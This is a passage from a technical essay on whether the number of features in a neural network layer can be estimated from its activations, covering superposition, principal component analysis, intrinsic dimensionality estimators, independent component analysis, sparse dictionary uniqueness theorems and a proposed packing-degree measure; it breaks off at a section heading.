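In a layer with superposition, the same rule can miss nearly all the features. Suppose 1,000 features with variance 1 have random directions in 100 dimensions, and five more features have variance 50. The thousand produce eigenvalues between about 4.7 and 17.3, while the five produce eigenvalues around 60. The rule would keep five components, although there are 1,005 features, because the elbow separates strong features from weak ones. A single feature stands out in this example only if its variance is more than about 4.2 times that of the others. The five strong features also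 lower the participation ratio from 91 to 54, so adding features can reduce the measured dimensionality.

### Correlated features

The features so far have varied independently, but real features are usually correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. When features are correlated, the diagonal matrix S becomes the full covariance matrix of the features, and N in the formula becomes approximately the participation ratio of that matrix.

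Even weak correlations between features can substantially lower the participation ratio of the activations. If 1,000 features with equal variances and random directions in 100 dimensions have a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the formula of Dahmen and colleagues gives an N of only about 91. The participation ratio of the activations is then roughly 48, compared with 91 for independent features.

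Correlations can also change which features a network stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model with six features and two hidden dimensions. The features came in three pairs whose members were always active together but had unrelated values. When each pair was active on no more than about 5% of inputs, the network stored all six features as a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became less sparse, one pair had collapsed at activity levels of about 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three at 25% to 50%. At higher levels, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

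When a pair with values a and b collapses, the network stores the pair's first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and drops the second, (a − b)/√2. The active values were uniform between 0 and 1, so for rare features the sum has seven times the variance of the difference, and storing one direction keeps about seven-eighths of the pair's variance. This is a reasonable compromise, but it loses the individual values of a and b, which the hexagon could still represent when the features were sparse enough.

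Principal component analysis of the hidden layer would not detect the collapse. When the features form a regular hexagon made of three equivalent pairs, the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues. It also has two equal eigenvalues if each pair collapses onto one of three evenly spaced directions, forming a triangle. The participation ratio is 2 in both cases, although the network stores six values before the collapse and three combinations after it.

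In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlations that let features share dimensions without this loss. If the features' covariance matrix has rank at most m, a linear readout from m dimensions can recover every feature exactly, even though the features' directions overlap. The interference then helps, because one feature's activity contributes to the correct value of another. They point out that in the experiment with pairs, every principal component carried significant variance, so a network with too few dimensions had to merge distinct features.

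One test used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in the same circular pattern as principal component analysis. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. Principal component analysis therefore describes well how such a network stores its features when it has very few hidden dimensions and the correlations are strong. Even then, the components describe how the features vary together, and there are fewer components than features.

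### A few very large directions

Transformers often have a few neurons or directions with far more variance than the rest. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) defines an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five together held about 19%.

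This is enough to change the participation ratio drastically. If one direction holds a fraction q of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q², however evenly the rest is spread. For 9%, the limit is 123. A layer with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, for example, has a participation ratio of 1,000. If one direction instead holds 9% of the variance and the other 999 share the rest equally, the ratio falls to 112. At 17%, it falls to 34. The features in the other 999 directions are unchanged, except that their share of the variance is slightly smaller.

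A low measured dimensionality may come from a few unusual inputs. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the apparent compression of activations in the middle layers of language models mainly to very large activations on particular tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), especially the marker at the start of the text. If one token in a hundred has an extra component of length 100 in a fixed direction, and all other variation has a total variance of 1, the extra component accounts for 99% of the variance and the participation ratio is about 1.02.

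One remedy is to limit extreme values before calculating the covariance. *Latent Performance Profiling* does this as a check, clipping the five highest-variance dimensions at three standard deviations. But a high-variance direction may also be a feature the network uses. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* gives evidence that some language models store knowledge of a task in a single outlier dimension. If so, removing that dimension would make the spectrum look more even but leave out an important feature.

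### The rank as a lower bound

If the linear model holds exactly and there is no noise, the rank of C is a lower bound on the number of features, n, because every change in the activations is a weighted sum of the n feature directions, which span at most n dimensions. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, a rank of 300 means there are at least 300 features, and a rank of 1,000 means there are at least 1,000, with no upper limit.

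The rank of the covariance matrix is a lower bound on the number of features even if the features are dependent, dense or unequal in variance, and however their directions are arranged. A constant offset in the activations does not affect the bound, because covariance is computed from deviations from the mean. Using too few inputs can weaken the bound but not make it false, since the covariance matrix of P inputs has rank at most P − 1. The participation ratio never exceeds the rank, so it is also a lower bound under the same conditions, though usually a looser one.

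The bound holds only without noise, since a little noise on every neuron raises the rank to m even if the layer has only ten features. Discarding eigenvalues below a threshold restores the bound only if the threshold excludes all the noise, and setting it requires an independent estimate of the noise level.

It also requires each feature to contribute a single fixed direction scaled by its value. A nonlinearity can break this condition. Suppose one variable x ranges from 0 to 3 and three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). As x increases, the activations move first along (1, 0, 0), then along (1, 1, 0) and finally along (1, 1, 1). The covariance matrix has rank three although there is only one variable, so the rank bounds the number of features only if a variable that fills several dimensions counts as several features.

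## Why can activity be low-dimensional locally and high-dimensional overall?

The covariance matrix pools all inputs, so its eigenvalues describe the whole cloud of activations, not the area around any one point. When features are sparse, the cloud's local and overall dimensionality can differ greatly. Suppose three neurons represent three features along perpendicular directions, and each input activates exactly one feature, with a value that varies continuously. The activations then form three lines that cross at the origin. Around a typical point they vary along one line, but the whole cloud spans three dimensions. If each input activates two features instead, the activations form three planes, so they are two-dimensional around a typical point.

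Each set of k active features generally spans its own k-dimensional subspace, as long as none of the k directions is a linear combination of the others. The data fill a union of these subspaces, one for each set of features that are active together.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features in random directions. Each input activates 20 features chosen at random, and the feature values vary continuously, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Close enough to a typical point, every activation comes from the same 20 features, so the local dimensionality is 20. Across all inputs, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of 20 features, and together their subspaces span all 1,000 dimensions. The participation ratio over all inputs is about 909. Neither the local dimensionality nor the participation ratio is close to the number of features.

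The table varies the example, always with 1,000 dimensions.

| Features, n | Active at once, k | Feature values | Local dimensionality | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | continuous | 20 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 20 | continuous | 20 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | continuous | 20 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 5 | continuous | 5 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 20 | on or off | 0 | 909 |

The last row is a limiting case. If each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, each set of active features produces a single point, with no variation around it. The earlier one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂ is an example, because its activation can only be −1, 0 or 1.

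Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a language model's vocabulary is finite, so finite texts can produce only a countable set of points in any layer. Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimensionality of such a set is zero. Researchers who report a value of 10 or 20 for a language model are therefore describing how the points are spaced at some larger scale.

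### Measuring the dimensionality of a neighbourhood

The most direct way to measure local dimensionality is to group the inputs into clusters and run principal component analysis within each one. The number of components depends on the choice of clusters. A broad cluster mixes many sets of active features, which raises the number, while a cluster of 30 inputs cannot give more than 29 components.

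Nearest-neighbour estimators don't need clusters. The best known is TwoNN, which *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced. It uses only r₁ and r₂, the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional region, the number within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value x with probability x⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.035 in 20, because in high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate from P points as

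d = P / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

where the sum runs over all the points. An average log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimensionality of 20.

Using only two neighbours keeps the neighbourhood small, so changes in density and curvature matter less. But it also makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which dominates at the shortest distances. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 features, active features have values of typical size 1, and every neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise adds only 0.5% to the total variance. Yet two inputs with identical feature values would have activations about 0.45 apart, and the difference could point in any direction in the 1,000-dimensional space. In a neighbourhood smaller than that, most of the variation is noise, so the dimensionality is 1,000 rather than 20.

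Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) developed an alternative called Gride in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Gride can compare more distant neighbours, such as the 8th and the 16th, which makes it more robust to noise and lets researchers track how the estimate changes with scale. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) treats this tracking as necessary for finding the right estimate, and calculates 12 estimates for each language-model layer, doubling the neighbourhood each time.

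Larger neighbourhoods, though, may no longer be local. Collecting more data helps little. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many points.

The difficulty is worse for a union of subspaces. In the example, two random inputs share only 0.04 active features on average. Among 10,000 inputs, the one that overlaps most with a given input typically shares two of its 20 features. No practical sample would contain two inputs with the same active set, so a nearest-neighbour estimator would always compare points from different subspaces and could not measure the local dimensionality of 20. The method could work only if the same combinations of features recur, as they might when many texts share a word or a subject.

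Nearest-neighbour estimators also underestimate high dimensionalities. Researchers have long known about this bias, and Schulte and Rügamer show that it grows drastically as the true dimensionality rises towards the widths of modern networks.

### One word or many words

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured how the estimated dimensionality depends on neighbourhood size. They took passages from Wikipedia that each ended in a noun, and recorded a language model's activations at that last word. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranged from one to 10,000. They applied Gride with neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points, mainly to Qwen3-8B but also to seven other models.

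Passages ending in the same noun formed clusters, at least in the early and middle layers. With 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, a neighbourhood of 16 points usually stays inside one noun's cluster, so the estimate reflects how the model's activations for that noun vary with context. A neighbourhood of 512 includes at least 413 points from other nouns, so the estimate reflects how the nouns are arranged relative to one another. The shift between the two should begin when the neighbourhood is as large as the number of passages per noun and finish at twice that size, because Gride compares the distance to the farthest neighbour with the distance to the neighbour at half its rank. This rule has no adjustable parameters, and the measurements followed it in all eight models.

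Within clusters, datasets with fewer nouns gave higher dimensionality estimates, probably because more passages per noun capture more of its contextual variation. But across clusters, estimates rose with the number of nouns, levelling off once there were thousands.

The number of different words in a neighbourhood can change which part of speech appears to have the higher dimensionality. With a neighbourhood of 128 points, nouns appeared to have a higher dimensionality than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, with roughly four passages per noun and 230 per preposition. A noun's neighbourhood therefore largely contained other nouns, while a preposition's largely contained other uses of the same preposition. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages per word, prepositions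 had the higher dimensionality.

The features that represent a word's identity are constant within that word's cluster, so they add nothing to the local dimensionality, even though they are active on every input there. A local estimate therefore leaves out the features that make the inputs in a neighbourhood similar.

### Local subspaces in language models

Some evidence that language models have this structure comes from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) examined the model's seventh layer, which has 768 dimensions. It found that 14 principal components explained 90% of the variance on controlled prompts containing terms for times and dates, and 33 did on prompts with geographical terms. These counts are low partly because little else varies in controlled prompts.

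Their test on ordinary web text is more informative. They sorted 120,000 activations into 256 clusters and found the 16 leading principal components of each. They then reconstructed 30,000 new activations from these local subspaces and captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the first 256 principal components of the whole dataset.

The local method could combine up to 16 subspaces of 16 dimensions each for every activation, so it used up to 256 dimensions, the same number as the global method. The result therefore doesn't show that 16 local dimensions beat 256 global ones. The local method was still more flexible, because it chose its subspaces anew for each input from a set containing 4,096 directions in total, while the global method used the same 256 directions every time.

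Choosing the subspaces separately for each input helps even when the data has no structure. For example, if pure noise is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, any fixed set of 256 dimensions captures a third of the variance. If the 768 dimensions are divided into 48 perpendicular subspaces of 16 dimensions each, picking the 16 subspaces that best fit each input also uses 256 dimensions but captures about 47%. The gap of 9.5 percentage points in GPT-2 is therefore consistent with a union of subspaces, but it is not strong evidence for one. A stricter test would run the same procedure on Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix as the real activations. The result also does not imply that the local dimensionality is 16, because each reconstruction used up to 256 dimensions.

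Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a more complete local model, a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the cloud of activations as many overlapping Gaussian regions. Each region has its own centre and low-dimensional subspace, and all the regions share a noise term with a separate variance for each neuron. An activation is then approximately its region's centre plus an offset within that region's subspace. They trained mixtures with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Every region's subspace had ten dimensions.

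Some regions were narrow and centred on one word, such as "National", with local directions that separated its uses, such as in the names of sports leagues and the names of committees. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Adding regions made more of them narrow, especially in Gemma, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. Many themes also spanned several regions. Of the 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked in the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

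The number of local dimensions, ten, was chosen partly to keep training manageable, and the reconstruction errors suggest that it was too low to capture the variation. Replacing each activation with the nearest of an equal number of cluster centres, with no local directions, gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixture's. The ten directions therefore removed only about a quarter to a third of the squared error. The remaining error may come from noise, further local dimensions or both.

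Sparse autoencoders had smaller errors than all the mixtures in two of the four layers. Shafran and colleagues' table shows that the largest mixture had smaller errors in the other two, by a wide margin in one, although they describe the autoencoders as more accurate in every setting.

In another experiment, they fitted smaller mixtures and looked for the parts that control particular answers in Gemma-2-2B. The centres of the regions were enough to control answers about an entity's continent, country or language, and adding the local directions made almost no difference. But for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. So a local count of dimensions includes variables that determine an activation's place within its region, but leaves out those that determine which region it falls in.

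Estimates for single texts are also low. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the activations for all the words of one text as a cloud of points and mostly found intrinsic dimensionalities between 5 and 15, with scientific prose near 8 and fiction near 10.5. They excluded texts for which their main estimator was unstable or gave values outside the range 2 to 18, which narrows the spread. They put the global linear dimensionality at about 60, but this estimate is indirect because it is the number of principal components at which explained variance correlated best with the intrinsic estimate.

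### From layer to layer

Researchers have often plotted intrinsic dimensionality against depth, and the curves look similar across models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that in six models the estimate rose from a moderate value to a peak in the middle layers. Osman and colleagues found a middle peak both within and across word clusters. For some datasets they also saw a second, sharper peak near the end, but they attribute it to the transition between the two regimes, as clusters of the same word loosen in the last layers.

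Schulte and Rügamer's estimates of intrinsic dimensionality rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Such a rise is often interpreted as the network expanding its representation to work out abstract properties of the text, before discarding what it doesn't need. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimensionality can't rise from one layer to the next. Nearly all the operations in a network are Lipschitz, meaning that they can't stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, and the paper proves that no such operation can increase the intrinsic dimensionality of the data passing through it.

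They traced the rise to the distances to near and far neighbours, which grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This pushed the ratios of those distances towards 1 and raised the estimates. The curves of the estimates also closely resembled that of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. An estimator meant to be local was therefore largely following a property of the whole spectrum, as one would expect if most neighbours come from different subspaces.

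However, the proof concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, so dimensionality measured at a finite scale can rise without contradicting it. A cloud shaped like a ribbon a thousandth as wide as it is long looks one-dimensional at most scales. A layer that multiplies its width by a thousand makes it look two-dimensional, although its exact dimensionality was always two. The middle peak may well reflect something real about how networks amplify differences between texts, but it isn't evidence that the middle layers contain more independent variables.

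The number of features can also change while the intrinsic dimensionality stays constant. For example, a layer can calculate "French text about a dog" from two existing features. This adds a feature but no new way for the activations to vary independently.

### From subspaces back to directions

At best, local dimensionality estimates k, the number of features that vary together around one point. It does so only if the features vary continuously and independently, the neighbourhood is small enough that the same features are active throughout it, and the noise is smaller than the neighbourhood. If each feature has several dimensions, as Dalili and Mahdavi assume in their model, the local dimensionality is the sum of the active features' dimensions, which is greater than k. Local dimensionality does not depend on n, the total number of features in the repertoire. A layer could gain a million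 features that are never active near a given point without changing the local dimensionality there.

Counting the subspaces instead of their dimensions doesn't give n either. Four features that occur two at a time produce six planes, and ten features produce 45. But if some pairs never occur together, there are fewer planes, so different numbers of features can produce the same number.

To identify individual features, we have to compare planes. The plane for features 1 and 2 and the plane for features 1 and 3 both contain the direction of feature 1. In a space with enough dimensions, they meet only along that line, while two planes with no common feature meet only at the origin. A single plane does not reveal the two feature directions inside it, because any two different directions in the plane span it equally well. Shafran and colleagues face this ambiguity within each of their regions,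 so they interpret the subspace as a whole rather than its individual axes. The ambiguity also remains for two features that always occur together, because no other plane contains only one of them.

Sharing directions between subspaces also makes the description manageable. In the example with 10,000 features, a model that gave every active set its own subspace would need up to 4 × 10⁶¹ subspaces, but they all reuse the same 10,000 directions. Counting subspaces therefore becomes a problem of finding those directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

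## Can any statistic of the activations fix the number of features?

A covariance matrix describes the activations two neurons at a time. Statistics that combine three or more neurons contain more information, and cumulants are the easiest of these to calculate. For a single variable, the second cumulant is the variance, the third measures skew, and the fourth is the fourth moment about the mean minus three times the squared variance. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3. The cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants, so cumulants are simple to work out for the linear feature model.

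### The pentagon and the hexagon again

Suppose that n independent features with identical distributions have evenly spaced directions in a plane. Project the activations onto a line at angle φ. A feature whose direction is at angle θⱼ contributes its value times cos(φ − θⱼ), so if κᵣ is the r-th cumulant of one feature, the r-th cumulant of the projection is

κᵣ Σⱼ cosʳ(φ − θⱼ).

At second order the sum is n/2, the eigenvalue found earlier for every polygon. For the third and fourth orders, two identities help:

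cos³ x = (3/4) cos x + (1/4) cos 3x,

cos⁴ x = 3/8 + (1/2) cos 2x + (1/8) cos 4x.

A term in cos sx sums to zero over n evenly spaced directions unless s is a multiple of n. With five or six directions, every cosine term above vanishes, so the third powers sum to 0 and the fourth powers to 3n/8. The third and fourth cumulants, like the variance, are then the same along every line in the plane, so they don't show where the features point.

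The excess kurtosis of the projection is 3γ/(2n), where n is the number of features and γ is the excess kurtosis of a single feature. We can therefore find n from it only if we know γ, which depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose the pentagon's features are each active on 5% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hexagon whose features are each active on about 4.26% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.986, has the same covariance and the same third- and fourth-order cumulants. For rare features, γ is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that a feature is active, so the kurtosis depends mainly on np, the average number of features active at once. The same is true of random directions in many dimensions, where the excess kurtosis along a typical line is about 3γ/n.

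A scatter plot clearly shows the difference between the two codes. Out of 1,000 inputs to the pentagon layer, about 770 activate no feature and land on the origin, and about 200 activate exactly one and land on one of five rays, compared with six rays for the hexagon. The cumulants first differ at fifth order, where the pentagon's sum is (5/16) cos 5φ and the hexagon's is zero.

So the full distribution can reveal the number of features when low-order statistics do not, but this depends on how the features themselves are distributed. If they are normally distributed, all their cumulants above the second are zero, and the pentagon, the hexagon and two perpendicular features can all produce exactly the same round cloud of activations. No statistic could then distinguish them, even with unlimited data. Any count of features from activations therefore needs assumptions about how the features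 are distributed.

### Independent features

Independent component analysis assumes that the features, called sources in its literature, vary independently. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations determines the sources' directions, apart from their order and scale. When there are no more sources than observed dimensions, the model is identifiable if and only if at most one source is normally distributed. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) extends this result to the overcomplete case, where there are more sources than dimensions. It gives an exact condition on the directions. For typical directions, the condition depends only on the numbers of sources and dimensions.

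Width helps because it provides more equations for each unknown. In a plane, the fourth-order cumulants contain only five distinct numbers, too few to determine six directions and their strengths. In 1,000 dimensions they contain about 42 billion, far more than the 10 million coordinates needed to specify 10,000 directions.

The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) requires the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ to be linearly independent, where wᵢ is the direction of source i. In m dimensions, this limits the number of sources to m(m + 1)/2, which is three in the plane and 500,500 in 1,000 dimensions. Meeting this limit isn't always enough. Three features arranged in a triangle in the plane have linearly independent matrices, but their fourth cumulant is the same in every direction.

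Even an identifiable model may need an impractical amount of data. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, studied sources with evenly spaced directions in a plane. They assumed that the number of sources, their distribution and the length of their directions were known, leaving only the rotation of the whole arrangement to estimate. With ten sources 18 degrees apart, estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with at least 75% probability takes at least 60 million observations. The required number grows exponentially with the number of sources.

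The difficulty comes from the trigonometric sums. The sources are symmetric, so ten of them lie along 20 evenly spaced rays, and no cumulant below the twentieth order depends on the rotation. At the twentieth order, the sum varies with direction by only about one part in 92,000.

This is an unfavourable case, because the sources aren't sparse and their distribution is fairly close to normal. It also shows that counting sources can be easier than locating them. Each source has an excess kurtosis of γ = 4, and the projections have an excess kurtosis of 0.6. If γ is known, setting 3γ/(2n) equal to 0.6 gives n = 10 sources.

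### Sparse features

Sparse coding assumes that at most k features are active on any input, instead of assuming independence. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that enough such data determines the feature directions and their values, up to order and scale. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k directions, and that no two different lists of feature values with at most k non-zero entries produce the same vector. This second assumption, the spark condition, requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least 2k dimensions.

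The proof compares subspaces. Suppose many inputs activate the same k features. A rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of k directions, so with enough inputs, one of those sets must account for k linearly independent activations. That set then spans the same subspace as the k true features. Once every such subspace has a match in the rival dictionary, the intersections of the subspaces determine the individual directions.

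The proof needs many inputs. It is enough to draw k + 1 random inputs for every possible set of k features, which means 3 × 45, or 135, inputs for ten features active two at a time. The number rises to about 650,000 for 100 features active three at a time, and to about 8 × 10⁶² for 10,000 features active 20 at a time.

These numbers are sufficient but may be far from necessary. In one experiment, Hillar and Sommer cut photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compressed them by half with a random matrix. The directions learned from the compressed patches looked random. But correlating their activations with the original patches recovered the small striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs, with far fewer samples than the theorem assumes.

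The theorem doesn't determine the number of features, though, because it compares the true dictionary only with others that have the same n and k. If n is unknown, we also have to rule out dictionaries of other sizes.

### The atomic-features theorem

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a result that allows both numbers to vary. They assume that a layer's activations are exactly h = Wf, where at most k of the n features are active at once and none has a negative value. They also assume a stronger version of the spark condition, which requires every linear combination of up to 2k directions to be at least a fixed fraction as long as its coefficient vector.

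A rival dictionary has n′ directions, uses at most k′ of them on any input and satisfies the same kind of condition. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it has the same n and k, if k′ < k, or if both n′ < n and k′ < 2k. They prove that if the features are rich enough, any efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly is the true one, up to the order of its features. A smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must therefore use at least 2k features on some input.

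Richness means that every set of k features occurs together in enough different proportions that the resulting activations don't fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. The hard part of the proof is showing that k′ < 2k implies n′ ≥ n. Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival directions needed to build it, then show that enough links exist to pair every true direction with a different rival direction.

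A layer with two neurons shows why the factor is two. Suppose that every input activates one of three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and that its strength varies continuously. A dictionary with only the first two directions also reproduces every activation, because the third is a combination of them. But it needs two features at once for inputs that activate the third feature, twice as many as the three-feature dictionary needs.

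The first two features might be "French text" and "text about a dog", and the third "French text about a dog". All three features together fit the data perfectly, but so do the first two alone. The theorem gives a count of three because only the three-feature description satisfies the richness condition. If French and dog were the only true features, richness would require texts with both to have them in many different proportions, but here the two always have equal strength.

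If the assumptions hold, the number of features is the size of the smallest dictionary that reproduces every activation using the smallest possible k. This definition can't be applied directly to a finite dataset, because a dictionary that gives each input its own direction reproduces the data with k = 1. If no two inputs point in nearly the same direction, the number of "features" is then the number of inputs.

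### Do real activations meet the conditions?

The first condition is that activations are exact linear sums of features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, offer some evidence that this is roughly true. They added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. This supports approximate addition for pairs of objects, which is a much weaker claim than an exact sum over thousands of features.

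They also cite a proof that some classifiers learn representations that are linear in the variables behind the data, but the proof assumes equal numbers of variables and dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition. Simple addition also can't record which colour goes with which shape. If the only features were the two colours and the two shapes, a blue triangle with a red square would give the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle. A network that distinguishes these pictures must either have further features for the combinations or combine features in some way other than simple addition.

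The second condition limits the number of active features, k. Nobody has measured k for a trained language model independently of a fitted dictionary. Shi and colleagues list sparsity among the assumptions of dictionary learning that may fail, and report that one analysis of what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained includes a dense component. Any features that are active on nearly every input should be counted, even though they don't fit a sparse model.

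No one can check the condition on directions without already knowing them. Even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training meets it only when k = 1, because four directions in a plane cannot be linearly independent. But with each feature absent 90% of the time, about 8% of inputs activate two or more features, so the theorem doesn't apply to that network.

Richness is the least realistic condition. Some features exclude each other, such as a text being entirely in French and entirely in Japanese, and some imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". Features that are only on or off fail the condition whenever k is above one. Strictly speaking, every language model with a limited input length also fails it, because the model can produce only finitely many points, and a finite number of lines through the origin can cover them all.

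Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one parent feature and two children. It guarantees that a good enough dictionary finds when each feature is active, but not that it recovers the feature's exact direction. They also acknowledge that the strength of their uniqueness theorem could count as evidence against its starting assumption, since dictionaries fitted to real activations vary so much.

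Their test of the theory doesn't require knowing n. They prove that, under somewhat different conditions, a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones, so these should reappear in larger dictionaries. They trained sparse autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.

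The theory predicts this persistence, but observing it does not give an estimate of n, which Peng and colleagues describe as unknown and probably very large. They leave tests on the internal layers of language models to future work. The uniqueness theorems also apply to ideal dictionaries, which trained sparse autoencoders may not find.

### What a test for superposition has to specify

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a statistical test could detect superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that this question needs reformulating if the test uses only activations. The answer depends on which features are listed, how much error is tolerated and which decoders are permitted. Shi and colleagues also reformulate the question of how many features a model has, because the number of features it can represent, the number it can read out together and the number it can compute can all differ.

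They propose a measure called the packing degree in place of a general test. It starts from the largest set of listed features that meets two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of another in the set, and a single decoder of the permitted kind must read every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The packing degree is the size of this set divided by the layer's dimension m, or zero if no such set exists. A value above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than dimensions.

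For the code h = f₁ − f₂, the packing degree depends heavily on the tolerance and on which decoders are allowed. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the ReLU decoder has an R² of 0.947. The packing degree is then 2 at a tolerance of 0.1, but zero at a tolerance of 0.01, even with the best possible decoder. If only linear decoders are allowed, it is zero for any tolerance below 1/2.

The list of features matters just as much, because changing it can change the packing degree even when the activations stay the same. In the two-neuron layer with three rays, listing three features gives a packing degree of 1.5 if the decoder may be nonlinear. Listing only "French" and "dog", and treating the third ray as both together, gives zero because those two directions are perpendicular.

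Measuring the packing degree also requires information from outside the layer, because each listed feature's value must be known for each input. Showing that the packing degree is high is relatively easy, since it only requires finding enough features that one decoder can read. Showing that it is at most 1 requires proving that no permitted decoder does better, and even then the result covers only the listed features.

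Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks they surveyed. The main obstacle is that no trained network has a complete and independently justified list of features. Models trained on board games come closest because the board state supplies many candidate features, but even their lists are incomplete.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

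A more basic objection to counting features from activations is that activations don't show what the rest of the network does with them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that studying a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the data, instead of features of the model, which the network's own computations use.

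For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from a variable x. The activations lie on two perpendicular rays, so a sparse dictionary would have two features, one for positive x and one for negative x. If the next layer only adds the neurons together, the network uses a single quantity, |x|. If it subtracts the second from the first, the network uses x. The activations have the same distribution in both networks, so no statistic of them depends on which quantity the network uses.

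The example also illustrates Bushnaq's argument, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations, contrary to a common assumption. A linear readout along (1, 1) gives |x| exactly, but multiplying |x| by a fixed direction cannot reproduce activations that lie on two different rays. The theorems about dictionaries assume that the activations can be rebuilt from the features, which does not follow from being able to read every feature from the activations.

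How often this happens in real networks is unclear. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that it contained no decisive argument, and was told in reply that this was true and was the reason for the "may" in the title. Training might well produce activations whose statistical structure mostly matches what later layers use, but checking this would require examining those layers.

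One way to check is to calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would alter the output. In the network that adds its two neurons, the gradient always points along (1, 1), the direction the network uses. Another way is to change the activations and observe the effect. Shi and colleagues note that a count based on such interventions would still need rules about which changes are allowed, how large an effect must be, and when two directions count as the same feature.

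## What happens when principal components and sparse dictionaries are applied to the same activations?

Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders usually find different directions in the same activations. A study of two models of gene activity treats this disagreement as evidence of superposition, though it may not be.

### 82,525 latents and 50 axes

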